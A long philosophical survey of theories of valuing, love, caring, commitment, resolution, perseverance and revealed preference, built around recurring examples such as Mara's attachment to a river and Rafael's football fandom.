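Kolodny (2003), in *Love as Valuing a Relationship*, treated love as a kind of valuing in which belief is central. As Franklin-Hall and Jaworska explain in *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, he thinks that to love someone is partly to believe that you have a valuable kind of relationship with them, such as friendship or marriage, and that this relationship makes your loving concern appropriate.

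Kolodny imagines a man who publishes an admiring biography of a woman, then meets her, falls in love and marries her. Years later, an accident erases all his memory of the relationship, but he still remembers the portrait in his book. Kolodny thinks nobody would expect him to go on loving her. He can admire her as much as he did when he wrote the book, but he has lost his reason for loving her, which was the relationship.

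This view helps explain why love can last. In *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, Wong points out that people fall in love for reasons, yet their love can continue when those reasons change. Suppose a woman loves her husband for his wit. If that were her only reason, she should stop loving him when a stroke slows his speech, or transfer her love to someone wittier. Their shared history explains why she does neither, since it survives the stroke and she has no such history with the wittier person.

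The belief requirement raises a problem about young children, however. Kolodny grants that they can't think of their relationship with their parents as one of a valuable kind, and so love their parents only "by analogy", which many parents would find hard to accept.

### Stability as part of the definition

Anderson's and Kolodny's accounts make lasting attitudes likely, but Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, includes stability in her description of valuing. She treats valuing as a first-order conative attitude, one directed at the thing itself and closer to wanting than to believing. This attitude grounds motivational and emotional dispositions that are stable "across time and circumstances". It also grounds dispositions to deliberate in certain ways and some other cognitive dispositions, such as attending to the thing and to whatever the person believes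 is related to it.

The attitude differs from Lewis's desire to desire because it is first-order, and from Smith's belief because it is conative. The word "grounds" suggests that valuing underlies the dispositions, although some philosophers hold that valuing consists in them.

Her two kinds of stability exclude different people. The student whose ideals change every couple of months lacks stability over time, and the man who picked up cans on the towpath but not in town lacks stability across circumstances. The disposition has to be stable, but the feelings and actions it produces can vary a great deal. Mara may be delighted by a kingfisher in June and furious about a spill in March, both because she values the river.

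A new disposition can also be stable. The woman who sincerely committed herself to a river yesterday could already meet Svavarsdóttir's condition, if her dispositions would survive a change of season and company.

Svavarsdóttir also thinks people use emotion to find out what is valuable. They get clear about what a thing is like and see whether their response gives them at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. This is puzzling because people also ask whether a thing has value in order to criticise their attachment to it, and their response seems a poor check if the attachment itself produces it.

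She suggests that philosophers who, like Lewis, define value by people's responses could answer that the point of asking may be the exercise of thinking and feeling itself. An oracle who gave the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you have just started a thriller. On this view, if Mara wonders in February whether the river is worth her Saturdays, she should go and look at it again. That could strengthen her attachment or end it, so reflection can change how stable the attachment is as well as reveal it.

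### Scheffler's four conditions

Samuel Scheffler's essay on valuing opens his collection *Equality and Tradition* (2010). As the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he argues that valuing is a distinctive attitude that can't be reduced to desiring a thing or to believing it valuable. He gives four conditions for valuing something other than as a means, which Kubala illustrates with going to the opera. A woman who values it meets them as follows:

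1. She believes that going to the opera is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances. The finale of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* leaves her ecstatic, and she is disappointed when bad weather forces a cancellation.
3. She is disposed to experience these emotions as appropriate. She isn't embarrassed about being moved to tears, or troubled by how upset she was at missing a premiere.
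4. She is disposed to treat certain facts about opera as reasons for action. A new production, for example, is a reason to keep Thursday evening free.

Some of the people who caused trouble for earlier theories meet only some of these conditions.

| Person and object | Believes it valuable | Has emotions about it | Finds them appropriate | Treats it as a source of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, the executive, and evenings with his family | Yes | Hardly any | Too few to judge | Yes, once he resolves to |
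| The unwilling addict and his drug | No | Yes | No | No |
| The spurned father and his child's good | Probably | Yes | He may not | Not if he has decided to ignore it |
| Rafael and football | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conditions account well for Martin, who met Bratman's requirements while still finding his family a chore. They also explain why the addict doesn't value his drug even though it strongly affects his emotions. The father is harder to classify, since he lies awake over a child whose wishes he has decided to disregard. Scheffler could reply that the fourth condition concerns a disposition, which may survive the father's decision. If the hospital called to say that the child was hurt, he would probably go at once, without thinking of his decision.

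None of the four conditions mentions time. Dispositions usually outlast the occasions on which they operate, but a person could acquire all the required dispositions in one month and lose them in the next. In his next essay, Scheffler identifies personal projects, relationships with other people, and membership of groups as the main things people value. All of these take time, so people who value them are normally involved with them for a long while and have little opportunity to value them only briefly.

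### What emotion adds to a policy

Suppose Mara is on a train, a hundred miles from home, when she reads that a factory has polluted the river. If she values the river as Scheffler describes, she is alarmed at once, even though she has no decision to make. If she had only a policy of giving the river weight when she deliberates, the policy would not apply until she got home.

Mara's alarm also gives us reason to expect other emotions from her. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska use the example of someone who cares about a university. This person worries when it is in trouble, gets angry with people who harm it, feels relief when the trouble passes, and would mourn if it closed. Each of these responses makes sense only as part of the pattern. If Mara feared for the river on Tuesday but was indifferent on Friday when it turned out to be safe, we might wonder whether she had been afraid for something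 else, perhaps the value of her house.

Franklin-Hall and Jaworska add that people who care about something continuously watch for changes that affect it. They tend to see actions that would help it as things to be done, even when they believe those actions aren't worth the trouble, and they are reluctant even to consider harming it. This extends valuing to situations nobody has planned for. Millgram's professor in 1930s Germany had no policy that would require him to flee, but he could still have been frightened for the people he loved.

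Grief continues even when there is nothing left to do. If the council permanently buries the river in a concrete pipe, a policy of protecting it no longer applies to anything. A person who loved the river will still miss it, and may be sad for years whenever she crosses the car park above it. A theory that covers only action and deliberation leaves out this sadness, which is some of the best evidence that the river mattered to her for more than what she could do there.

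But emotions don't always show that someone values a thing for its own sake. The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed that people value a thing in this way if and only if they have a positive emotional disposition towards it. Tenen replies with the case of a driver whose newly repaired car breaks down. The driver scowls at it and slams the bonnet, despite having another car available and wanting this one only for transport. Grief isn't a reliable test either, because although people don't grieve for mere tools, they can value a pleasure for its own sake without grieving when it ends. Tenen doubts that any emotion or set of emotions always distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else.

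### Whether an agent without emotions could value

On Gaus's and Scheffler's accounts, an agent without emotions could not value anything for its own sake. On Bratman's account it could, provided that it can have desires and policies. The answer is less clear on T. M. Scanlon's definition. He held that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes towards it and for acting in certain ways. Such an agent might think it had every reason to admire a river and still be unable to admire it.

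Suppose an illness takes away all of Mara's emotions but leaves her beliefs, memories and plans as they were. She stays on the rota, votes as before, and checks the water reports every Monday because she knows that alarm will no longer prompt her to check them. Protecting the river is still her end, and it may be a very stable one, in some ways more stable than before, since she never gets discouraged. But if the river died, she would give up that end and feel no loss.

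Mara still seems committed to the river, but it seems misleading to say without qualification that she values it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an emotion. If her attention still jumped to any mention of the river, and a threat to it still pushed other plans aside before she had thought about it, she would have much of what Franklin-Hall and Jaworska describe, even if she felt nothing. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum 2024), which offers a definition intended for doctors, divides that ability into having values, having access to them, reasoning with them, and acting on the result. Mara could do all of this if her commitment counted as a value, so the question is what it takes to have values.

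Mara gives weight to the river because of what it meant to her before she was ill. An agent that had never felt anything would have no such history, and if Svavarsdóttir is right about how people discover what is valuable for its own sake, it couldn't discover this in the ordinary way. It could accept other people's word, or adopt a policy arbitrarily and keep to it. It could still have a lasting end in either case, but it is harder to see why that end would matter to it.

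### Rafael after the tournament

The table also shows that Rafael, the man in Munich caught up in a football tournament, lacks only the belief that football is valuable. Kubala uses him to argue that valuing doesn't require this belief. Rafael thought that footballers were overpaid for the good they do, that sport stirs up rivalries which sometimes turn violent, and that spectators were mostly wasting their time. He becomes a fan without changing any of these views.

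At first, Rafael hasn't noticed that he values football. Kubala calls this situation Ignorance. A defender of Scheffler could say that Rafael is at least disposed to believe that football is valuable, and would believe this if he thought about it. Kubala answers that the only evidence for this disposition is Rafael's new emotions and behaviour. Those emotions and behaviour would then explain why anyone attributes the belief to him, and the belief would not be what makes his attitude a case of valuing.

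In the later stage, which Kubala calls Denial, Rafael knows how attached he is to football but still says it isn't a worthy pursuit. Kubala would test whether he values football or only the excitement by seeing if his interest outlasts the tournament. This tests stability across contexts as much as over time, because the crowds are gone but the football remains. A fuller test would also check whether Rafael is just as happy at a street carnival, which has crowds but no football. If he loses interest once the crowds go home, he may have valued only the excitement, or he may have valued football for three weeks and then stopped. Scheffler's other three conditions, which Kubala keeps, allow someone to value something for only three weeks. On Svavarsdóttir's definition, Rafael would not have valued football at all unless something unusual had destroyed an otherwise stable attitude.

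An example in D'Arms's *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing* (2014) shows why a change of company is so informative. A man on a date laughs, sincerely and in the right places, at a story told by a woman he finds beautiful and interesting. The next day he repeats the story to a friend and realises that it isn't very funny. D'Arms says that the man did find it funny, but that it isn't funny by the standard of his sense of humour, which is a more stable subset of his tendencies to be amused. People can also fail to laugh at an excellent joke because they detest the person telling it. A single emotional reaction can therefore mislead an observer in either direction, as well as the person who has it.

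Another objection to Kubala is that Rafael must implicitly believe that football is valuable. Kubala considers this using the example of a trashy television show that he watches regularly and would be upset to see cancelled, though he can't name anything valuable about it. He might have picked up a belief in its value without noticing, as people pick up biases, but he sees no reason to think so except a wish to save Scheffler's theory. He also denies that the show has only personal value, like a tattered childhood doll, because anyone could be attached to the show in the way he is, while nobody else could have his relationship with the doll.

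Kubala is less convincing on a further objection, that people can't experience their emotions as appropriate without believing that the object is good. He replies that anger at an insult seems appropriate although nobody thinks the insult is good. But the angry person does think the insult is bad, so the anger still rests on a judgement of value. Kubala also says that the television show's cancellation would seem to merit sadness, if only because Rafael is emotionally vulnerable to it. If that were enough, any emotion could justify itself. But Rafael meets Scheffler's third condition if it requires only something weaker, that he feel no conflict about his disappointment and see no reason to be rid of it. Svavarsdóttir gives a similar example, which many people will recognise in themselves, of caring about having very clean and neat surroundings while doubting that this has great value.

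Franklin-Hall and Jaworska would question whether Rafael's emotions are enough. They describe a woman who is glad when the local team wins, tense when a game is close and disappointed when it loses, but doesn't really care about the team because it isn't important to her. They admit that it is hard to say exactly what she lacks. They think caring requires, at a minimum, emotional dispositions that are pervasive and enduring. These must be present continually over a long time, not just in cycles, and must affect the person's mood and practical reasoning. Rafael could pass Kubala's test by watching every Saturday and still fail this one if a defeat never troubled him after the match.

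### How much memory valuing needs

Alzheimer's disease can destroy a person's memory while leaving much of their emotional life intact, so it helps to show which parts of the pattern are essential. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people have an interest in pleasant experiences and also critical interests, which are interests in things that make their lives genuinely better, such as achievements and relationships. He thought that people who have lost their sense of their life as a whole can no longer form a view of what is good for it, so their carers should be guided by the values they used to have.

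Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argued that some people with dementia can still generate critical interests. According to Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, she required only that a person who values something can give some account of what makes it good and recognise that better reasons might change this judgement. The judgement can be about what seems right here and now. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this sense, even if they can't tell the story of their own lives.

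In later work, Jaworska argued that the capacity to care is enough to give a person's present outlook authority over what is good for them. Caring, as she describes it, requires an intense, cohesive and sustained pattern of emotional vulnerability and attention, but not a judgement that the object is good, or pride or shame about how one treats it. She thus requires less thought than in 1999 and emphasizes persistence more. This change seems sensible. If a person can explain at breakfast why it is good to help the nurse but has no interest in it by lunch, she has made a judgement of value, but it is doubtful that helping the nurse matters to her.

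Franklin-Hall and Jaworska discuss Doris, a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's who appears in the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*. Doris no longer knows that the filmmaker, Debbie, is her daughter, and is astonished when Debbie tells her. Yet she speaks of a warm feeling about Debbie and Debbie's partner: "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it". On Kolodny's account, Doris may no longer love Debbie, because she no longer believes that they are mother and daughter, and has perhaps also lost the ability to see that such a relationship makes her concern appropriate.

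Franklin-Hall and Jaworska think that love depends less on an explicit grasp of reasons. They note that empathy and social emotions often survive until very late in Alzheimer's, and that Doris shows a lasting concern for Debbie's happiness and physical well-being. To love Debbie, she does need a sense of her as a particular person who continues to exist and has her own interests. A patient who confused Debbie with a television character might still be capable of love, but it would be less clear that it was Debbie she loved.

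Doris also says that her feeling struck her "just now", so a sceptic might suspect that it starts anew at each visit. We could test this by seeing whether she responds the same way to any kind visitor. If she worries when Debbie is late but not when a friendly nurse is, then she has kept some attitude specific to Debbie, even though she can't remember what it rests on. We could test the biographer like this too. Kolodny assumes that his love would disappear with his memories, but that depends partly on how emotions work, which we can't learn from the thought experiment.

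Jaworska also claims that caring holds a person's life together over time, much as Bratman claims policies do. She argues that attitudes at different times are indirectly connected when they refer consistently to the same object. Christopher Franklin objects that a person can believe the Lakers will win the championship and also want them to win it. Both attitudes are about the Lakers, but neither refers to the other. He is right that a shared object isn't enough, but the emotions involved in caring are more closely connected. Mara's relief on Friday makes sense only because she was afraid on Tuesday, whether or not she is thinking about Tuesday.

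Another of Franklin-Hall's examples is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and takes real joy in giving her family heirlooms to neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Franklin-Hall asks whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she has changed her mind. If she can't, he thinks the old value should still count as her last authentic verdict when others consider what is good for her, even though she has lost the feelings and the interest and so no longer values the heirlooms. His question distinguishes giving up a value from losing one, and her cheerful behaviour alone would not show which had happened.

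Franklin-Hall also asks why an attitude must be stable to affect what is good for someone. Perhaps only lasting attitudes can shape a large part of a life, but he thinks people can also benefit from a good they appreciate only in the moment. An hour of music may benefit Ms. Bell even if she never thinks of music again. This point is about what benefits people and gives no reason to call an hour's appreciation valuing.

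### Valuing as having a sentiment

In *Valuings as Sentiments* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2026), Rossi and Christine Tappolet propose that to value something is to have a particular sentiment towards it, so there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. They reject the assumption, made by most of these philosophers, that valuing is one attitude, even if it has several parts. They also object to the theories that valuing is a first- or second-order desire, a belief that something is valuable, caring, or a combination of these.

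The desire and belief theories already have trouble explaining Frankfurt's ice cream, Martin's wish to want time with his family, and the sagas that people call valuable without caring to read them. The view that valuing is caring is stronger, but it fits some ways of valuing better than others. A woman may admire a long-dead explorer all her life, read every biography of him and try to be as brave, without being concerned for his welfare, since nothing can now help or harm him. It seems natural to say that she values him by admiring him, and Anderson's account would also allow this.

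The word "sentiment" is used in two different ways here. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, when they discuss love, use it for an organised complex of dispositions to have various emotions, thoughts and desires and to pay attention in certain ways. *Value and the regulation of the sentiments* (2013) uses it for a state that comes in relatively brief bouts, and explicitly sets lasting attitudes aside. Mara's elation at the end of her first morning could be a case of valuing if sentiments were bouts of feeling, but not if they are lasting dispositions.

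The proposal handles the case of the spurned father well. His love for his child is a sentiment whether or not he approves of it, so he values the child, as most people would say. Scheffler's third condition makes that verdict harder to reach. But because the proposal doesn't require approval, it also counts as valuing some attitudes that people want to disown, such as a lingering infatuation with someone they have come to despise. Hatred is usually considered a sentiment too, and a man who has hated his brother for thirty years doesn't value him. The account therefore has to include only sentiments that favour their objects, and to explain why an infatuation that a person wishes to be rid of should count when an addict's craving does not.

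It also leaves open how long a sentiment must last. Suppose the man who ran a marathon to win a bet had trained for six months. He dreaded injury, felt relieved when his knee healed, planned his meals around his long runs, and was proud when he crossed the finish line. For half a year he had most of the pattern of emotion and deliberation that these philosophers describe, but he always meant it to end on race day.

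## Commitments, resolutions and temporary ends: 2004 to 2020

Ten weeks before the race, the marathon runner's knee swells. The bet is small and he could call it off, but he tells himself that he ought to carry on because he has decided to run. If this is a good argument, adopting an end gives people a new reason to pursue it.

The bootstrapping objection is that the argument would justify far too much. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the example of someone who intends to cut off their thumb at noon. That intention is no reason to do it. If it were, people could make any foolish act a little more reasonable just by deciding to do it. Korsgaard's existentialist, who thinks he gives himself a reason by choosing, would be an example of this bootstrapping.

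A decision can still change someone's reasons through its effects. If the runner's friends have bought train tickets to watch him, their purchase gives him a reason not to pull out. The harder question is whether having the end supports continuing to pursue it when the decision has had no such effects.

### Creating a reason by an act of will

Chang agrees that intentions don't create reasons, but she thinks commitments can. Suppose a woman has been seeing Harry on and off, and he needs a kidney. If she commits herself to him, she may gain a special reason to give him one of hers. Harry needn't know about the commitment, so it isn't a promise. She can make it in a flash, or discover years later that she made it without noticing. Reason need not require the commitment, so another woman in exactly the same relationship could sensibly not make it.

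Chang argues that no familiar attitude fits this description. People can decide to commit themselves, but they can't start believing or wanting something just by deciding to. A policy of treating Harry's needs as reasons comes closest, but she thinks it involves pretence. If his needs don't give the woman a reason, she is crediting them with a weight she knows they lack. If they do, the policy doesn't explain why. Chang concludes that a commitment is an act of will with the content "Let this be a reason!" She compares it to stipulating that "glig" means clearly written, interesting and insightful. Willing Harry's needs to be reasons makes them reasons for the woman, just as stipulating the word's meaning gives it that meaning for the person who stipulates it.

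Chang gives priority to "given" reasons, which don't depend on anyone's will, to stop people from willing whatever reasons they like. The reason not to cause needless suffering is a given reason. A person can create a further reason only when the given ones don't settle what to do.

| Given reasons about the kidney | Can she create a reason to give it? | What she then has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|
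| Neither choice is better, and they aren't equally good | Yes | Possibly to give it |
| Keeping it is better, but by no definite amount | Yes | Keep it, though the case for keeping it is weaker |
| Keeping it is better by a definite amount | No | Keep it |

Chang illustrates the middle row with an oncologist who is close to developing a cancer vaccine. The anaesthetic would set back her work, and committing herself to Harry can't make it right for her to donate.

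These limits stop a commitment from making a bad choice the best one, but not from adding weight to it. Chang accepts that a Mafioso who wills a reason to shoot his rival's kneecaps may have more reason to do it than before. She also says that a woman who has committed herself to a violent husband has less reason to leave than she otherwise would. This is the most serious difficulty for her theory, because the woman's commitment may explain why she finds it hard to leave, but it seems to add nothing in favour of staying. Chang could reply that the other reasons heavily outweigh this one. But the same reply could defend a slight reason to cut off one's thumb, and Chang denies that there is any such reason.

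The theory also does little to make ends last. It would help Sartre's young man, who could give himself most reason to stay with his mother by committing himself to her. But Chang allows that people can unmake commitments at will, and the reasons disappear when they stop willing them. As in the timing problem, the young man could drop the end and the reason together. Leaving Harry has bad consequences mainly because he has come to rely on the relationship, and someone committed to Harry Potter can stop tomorrow with almost no bad consequences.

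A person can also be committed without much of what other philosophers count as valuing. Chang describes a wife who despises her husband, has no desire to help him and doesn't believe the marriage has special value, but is still committed to him. She may keep his good as an end for decades, yet on Scheffler's account she would not value him.

### Intentions made to withstand temptation

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton asks how people keep an end when they badly want to drop it. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Someone who resolves to work all evening and gives in to the distractions they foresaw is weak-willed if giving in was unreasonable, whereas someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then fancies another is merely fickle. Giving in is sometimes reasonable. If a person resolves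 to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, it would be stubborn to go on.

Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. He cites experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, in which children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. Waiting was much harder when the children could see the cookies, unless the experimenters encouraged them to think of the cookies as somehow unreal. Holton thinks this is because seeing a cookie makes a child reconsider the decision to wait.

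Holton also argues that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. This evidence now looks weaker, because a later attempt by many laboratories to reproduce the effect cast doubt on it (Morton and Paul 2019, *Grit*). The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, also questions what it means to call willpower a distinct faculty and what would count as evidence for one. The idea that people persist by not reconsidering doesn't depend on willpower tiring like a muscle.

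Resolutions raise the bootstrapping problem again. On a wet morning in the sixth week of training, the runner's legs ache. If he had never resolved to train and were deciding from scratch, he might reasonably stay in bed, so it is hard to see how last month's decision could make it reasonable to get up. Holton replies that people who tend not to reopen such questions achieve more of their long-term aims. The runner would think it better to stay in bed if he reconsidered, but because he doesn't, he never has to count his resolution as a reason to get up.

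In his later work, Holton held that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to be deflected from it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first, and suggests that a second-order desire might hold out better. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the same objection to second-order desires, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Watson had made much the same objection to Frankfurt's higher-order desires. It is a good objection to the second intention, but a weaker one to the simpler idea that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them, as one child in Mischel's experiments did by taking a nap instead of thinking about the cookies.

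### The second glass of wine

Holton's defence doesn't help people who have already started to reconsider. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a woman who likes wine with dinner but also likes to work afterwards, so she has a rule of drinking only one glass. Halfway through dinner she reconsiders and decides that, just this once, two would be better.

One of Bratman's arguments for refusing the second glass is that her rule represents her better than her preference for another glass tonight. On his account of self-government, this is because the rule organises many evenings, while the preference shapes a single piece of reasoning. But a miser may have organised thirty years of his life around never spending money on his friends. If he is generous one evening, it isn't obvious that the rule represents him and the generosity doesn't.

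Bratman also argues that because stable plans are useful, there is a presumption in favour of the rule. He denies that the rule is an extra reason to refuse the wine, since that would risk bootstrapping. The presumption only means that breaking the rule needs a justification. A clear present preference would normally be justification enough, and sticking to the rule regardless would be what he calls "policy worship". But she knows that she will regret the second glass and be glad if she refuses it. He thinks this discredits her present preference and leaves the presumption in place.

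It is unclear how much the rule contributes here. If she will regret the wine because it spoils her evening's work, she seems to have enough reason to refuse it without a rule. If she will regret only that she broke the rule, the argument assumes that the rule matters. Bratman could say that expected regret shows only that she shouldn't trust tonight's preference, and that the rule then settles what to do. This reply is most plausible when one extra glass would do little harm but a habit of drinking extra would be harmful. Even then, the argument protects the rule only against passing changes in her preferences. If she came to prefer two glasses every night and never regretted them, it would give her no reason to go back to one.

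### Evidence of failure

People also give up ends they still value because they no longer expect to succeed. Suppose Mara sets out to bring trout back to the river and scores success at 100. She could instead restore a pond, which she scores at 60 and has a 90% chance of managing, for an expected value of 54. At first she gives the trout project a 60% chance, for an expected value of 60. Then the young fish die, and an uninvolved observer would lower the chance to 50%. If Mara agreed with the observer, the trout project's expected value would fall to 50, and the pond would have the higher expected value.

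Morton and Paul argue that someone who switched whenever the odds turned like this would need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult. A Chang-style reason might not help, because adding to the value of going on may not be enough for someone who despairs of success. Refusing to reconsider would be risky too, since quitting is sometimes right. They also discuss Berislav Marušić's view that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it. But someone with a hard goal often doesn't know whether effort will be enough, since success can depend on things they don't control, as Mara's depends on the trout.

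Their own proposal is that committing to a goal raises the amount of evidence one needs before changing one's mind about the chances of success. A student who is choosing between English, physics and political science can rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she can't do it. She should still respond to the exam by studying differently and keeping track of her progress, and if the bad results mount up, her confidence will eventually drop sharply.

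The proposal assumes that the same evidence can sometimes reasonably support more than one conclusion, which many philosophers deny. Concern for accuracy rules out some ways of responding to evidence. Morton and Paul think people can reasonably have, among those that remain, one that protects them from despairing too early. The observer has no project to protect, so he or she lacks this reason to wait for stronger evidence.

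They also respond to the bootstrapping worry. If an adult has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and has never managed it, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable for her to expect to become one. The higher standard applies only to new evidence, and what she already knows is decisive even by that standard. They don't recommend perseverance to everyone, either. A student with little money may lose his funding and have to leave college if he stays in a course and fails it, so he may do better to remain alert to early signs of failure.

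*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) asks how deliberation before a commitment fits with deliberation after it. Suppose a survey finds silt in the riverbed. If Mara reads it on Friday, while she is still choosing a project, she rules out the trout project. If she reads it on Monday, after committing herself, she remains hopeful, though the river and the survey are the same. Morton and Paul can say that either response to the survey is reasonable. Still, if Jonas asks whether he should spend his own weekends on the trout, she would do well to give him the observer's estimate as well as her own.

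*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) offers a rival explanation of perseverance, based on hope. Morton and Paul had already objected to this use of hope, because a person who believes that success is unlikely but acts on the hope of it answers the same question one way in belief and another in action. In any case, people who quit in despair may value the goal as much as they ever did.

### Ends that never require today

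Mara has to go to the river often enough, but she doesn't have to go on any particular Saturday, and there is no exact number of visits at which "often enough" begins. Missing one more Saturday will make no noticeable difference, but if she reasons this way every week, she will never go. Sergio Tenenbaum made cases like this central to his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), which he summarises in Philosophical Inquiries (2023).

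His example is someone writing a novel. On any given day she may prefer to take the day off, and she can reasonably do so. She is also permitted to write despite that preference, and over the years she must do so often enough to produce an acceptable novel. If she doesn't, she has been irrational over the whole period without being irrational on any one day.

A decision theorist might reply that there must be a last day on which she could safely put it off. Tenenbaum argues against this with another of Warren Quinn's puzzles. A scientist attaches a device to someone and pays her $100,000 each time she irreversibly turns it up one setting. She can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. If there were a last setting at which it was rational to stop, the next step would be irrational. But someone whose bad back already hurt that much would surely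 be reasonable to accept a single offer of $100,000 for the same tiny increase, so the increase itself can't be what makes the step irrational. The problem arises from the series, in which the person with the device is also pursuing a life without much pain.

Long actions also have gaps. A man baking a cake is still baking it while he checks on the cat. Mara can likewise be restoring the river during a month in which she does nothing about it, so her inactivity doesn't show that she has given up. Tenenbaum goes further and treats intending to do something later as doing it with a gap at the beginning. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that if a person never takes any steps, there is no action for the gap to be part of, and he compares such a gap to the hole in a doughnut that has been eaten.

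Sarah Paul, Morton's co-author, raises a different problem in the same issue of Philosophical Inquiries. Tenenbaum holds that people who know of no sure way to achieve something can't strictly have it as their end, only the end of trying. Paul replies that people who are really trying measure themselves by success. Staying out all night may be compatible with trying to finish a marathon the next day, but a sensible runner won't do it, because she wants to finish. Paul seems right, and her point applies to Mara's trout and most other difficult things people care about.

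Tenenbaum thinks people may give up their ends, but that doing so can reveal a fault. In one of his stories, two cowards are looking for the Holy Grail when they learn that a murderous rabbit guards the way. One keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit. The other decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home, and she does the same whenever an end turns out to be dangerous. She always takes the means to the ends she still has, but Tenenbaum thinks she is less than fully rational because her cowardice limits which ends she can pursue. A single abandoned goal would be poor evidence of such a fault, since people often have good reasons to stop.

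### Winning for an evening

People sometimes take up an end for a limited time and then drop it. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that players often adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle to achieve it. He calls this striving play, and contrasts it with achievement play, in which people care about the win itself. Suppose Mara plays chess with Jonas. For two hours she tries hard to win, and groans when he sees her trap coming. Soon after the game, she no longer cares who won.

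On Nguyen's account, Mara can really want to win while playing to enjoy herself. Nguyen's example is party games such as Twister, where the fun lies in falling over but falling on purpose spoils it. Players have to try sincerely to stay up, even though that isn't why they play. In the same way, Mara can't enjoy the struggle unless she is absorbed in trying to win. At nine o'clock she may want that bishop more than she has wanted anything all week.

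So a person can hold an end intensely and sincerely without valuing it for its own sake. Mara's choices away from the board are more informative than how long her end lasts. It is gone by bedtime, but even if she took it up again every Thursday for forty years, her lasting attachment might be to chess or to Jonas's company. Suppose she owns a book of openings that would let her beat him every week. Someone who valued winning for itself would read it, but she leaves it on the shelf because the games would be dull.

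The marathon runner who trained for six months is harder to classify. He always meant to stop on race day, but people can value things that have a planned end, as a teacher can value getting this year's class through their exams in June. It would help to know whether he would have kept training if his friend had cancelled the bet a month before the race. If he would have stopped with relief, he probably cared about the bet, but if he would have run anyway, finishing had come to matter to him, at least for a while.

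People also sometimes fail to drop an end they took up for the sake of something else. Nguyen worries about this with devices that score ordinary life, such as step counters. A man might buy one to improve his health and, three years later, still be pacing the landing at midnight on a sprained ankle to reach ten thousand steps. He is completely sincere in pursuing the goal, but if asked what he valued, he would probably say his health.

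## Inferring people's values from choices and words: 1938 to 2023

People's conduct and words often suggest different values. A neighbour who heard the man with the step counter pacing every night might never guess he was doing it for his health. For much of the twentieth century, many economists thought it safer to infer values from conduct.

### What consistent choices reveal

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that people expected from them. Nobody could measure utility, and in 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based instead on what they buy at given prices. If someone buys one collection of goods when she could have afforded another, economists now say she has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson assumed that she would not then buy the second when she could still afford the first, a rule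 known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Suppose Mara buys refreshments for the river volunteers. One Saturday a tea costs £1, a bun costs £2, and she has £12. She buys eight teas and two buns, although four teas and four buns would also have cost £12. The next Saturday a tea still costs £1, but a bun costs £3 and she has £16. She spends it all on four teas and four buns, although eight teas and two buns would have cost only £14, so her two purchases together break the axiom.

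If a shopper's choices never conflict, even through long chains of purchases, an economist can rank collections of goods so that the shopper always buys the highest-ranked one she can afford. The ranking helps predict what she will buy when prices change, without any claim about what she feels. In the older theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, choice follows from preference. Samuelson's theory instead starts with choice and treats preference as only a formal way of describing it.

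The method assumes that preferences are stable but cannot show that they are. When Mara's purchases conflict, an economist cannot determine from the receipts whether she is inconsistent, her tastes changed during the week, or everyone wanted tea on the first Saturday because it was freezing. Even years of consistent choices would not show her reason for buying tea, since people can also choose consistently for the sake of a wage, as the council worker who clears litter does.

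A participant in an informal online dialogue, *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, complains that people infer values from an agent's choices and then use those values to explain the same choices. If Mara's preference for tea is only a summary of her tea purchases, it can't also explain them.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued from the 1970s that choices mean little until we know the motives behind them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. By the usual standards this is inconsistent, since a second apple shouldn't change whether she prefers an apple to nothing. Her choices make sense once we know that she likes apples but thinks it's rude to take the last one.

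An economist could make the choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two" as different options. But he has to know that being last matters to the chooser, because if he could divide up the options however he liked, he could make any series of choices look consistent. Even Dowding (2002), replying to Sen in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that we have to look at people's motives and circumstances to tell whether they are being inconsistent.

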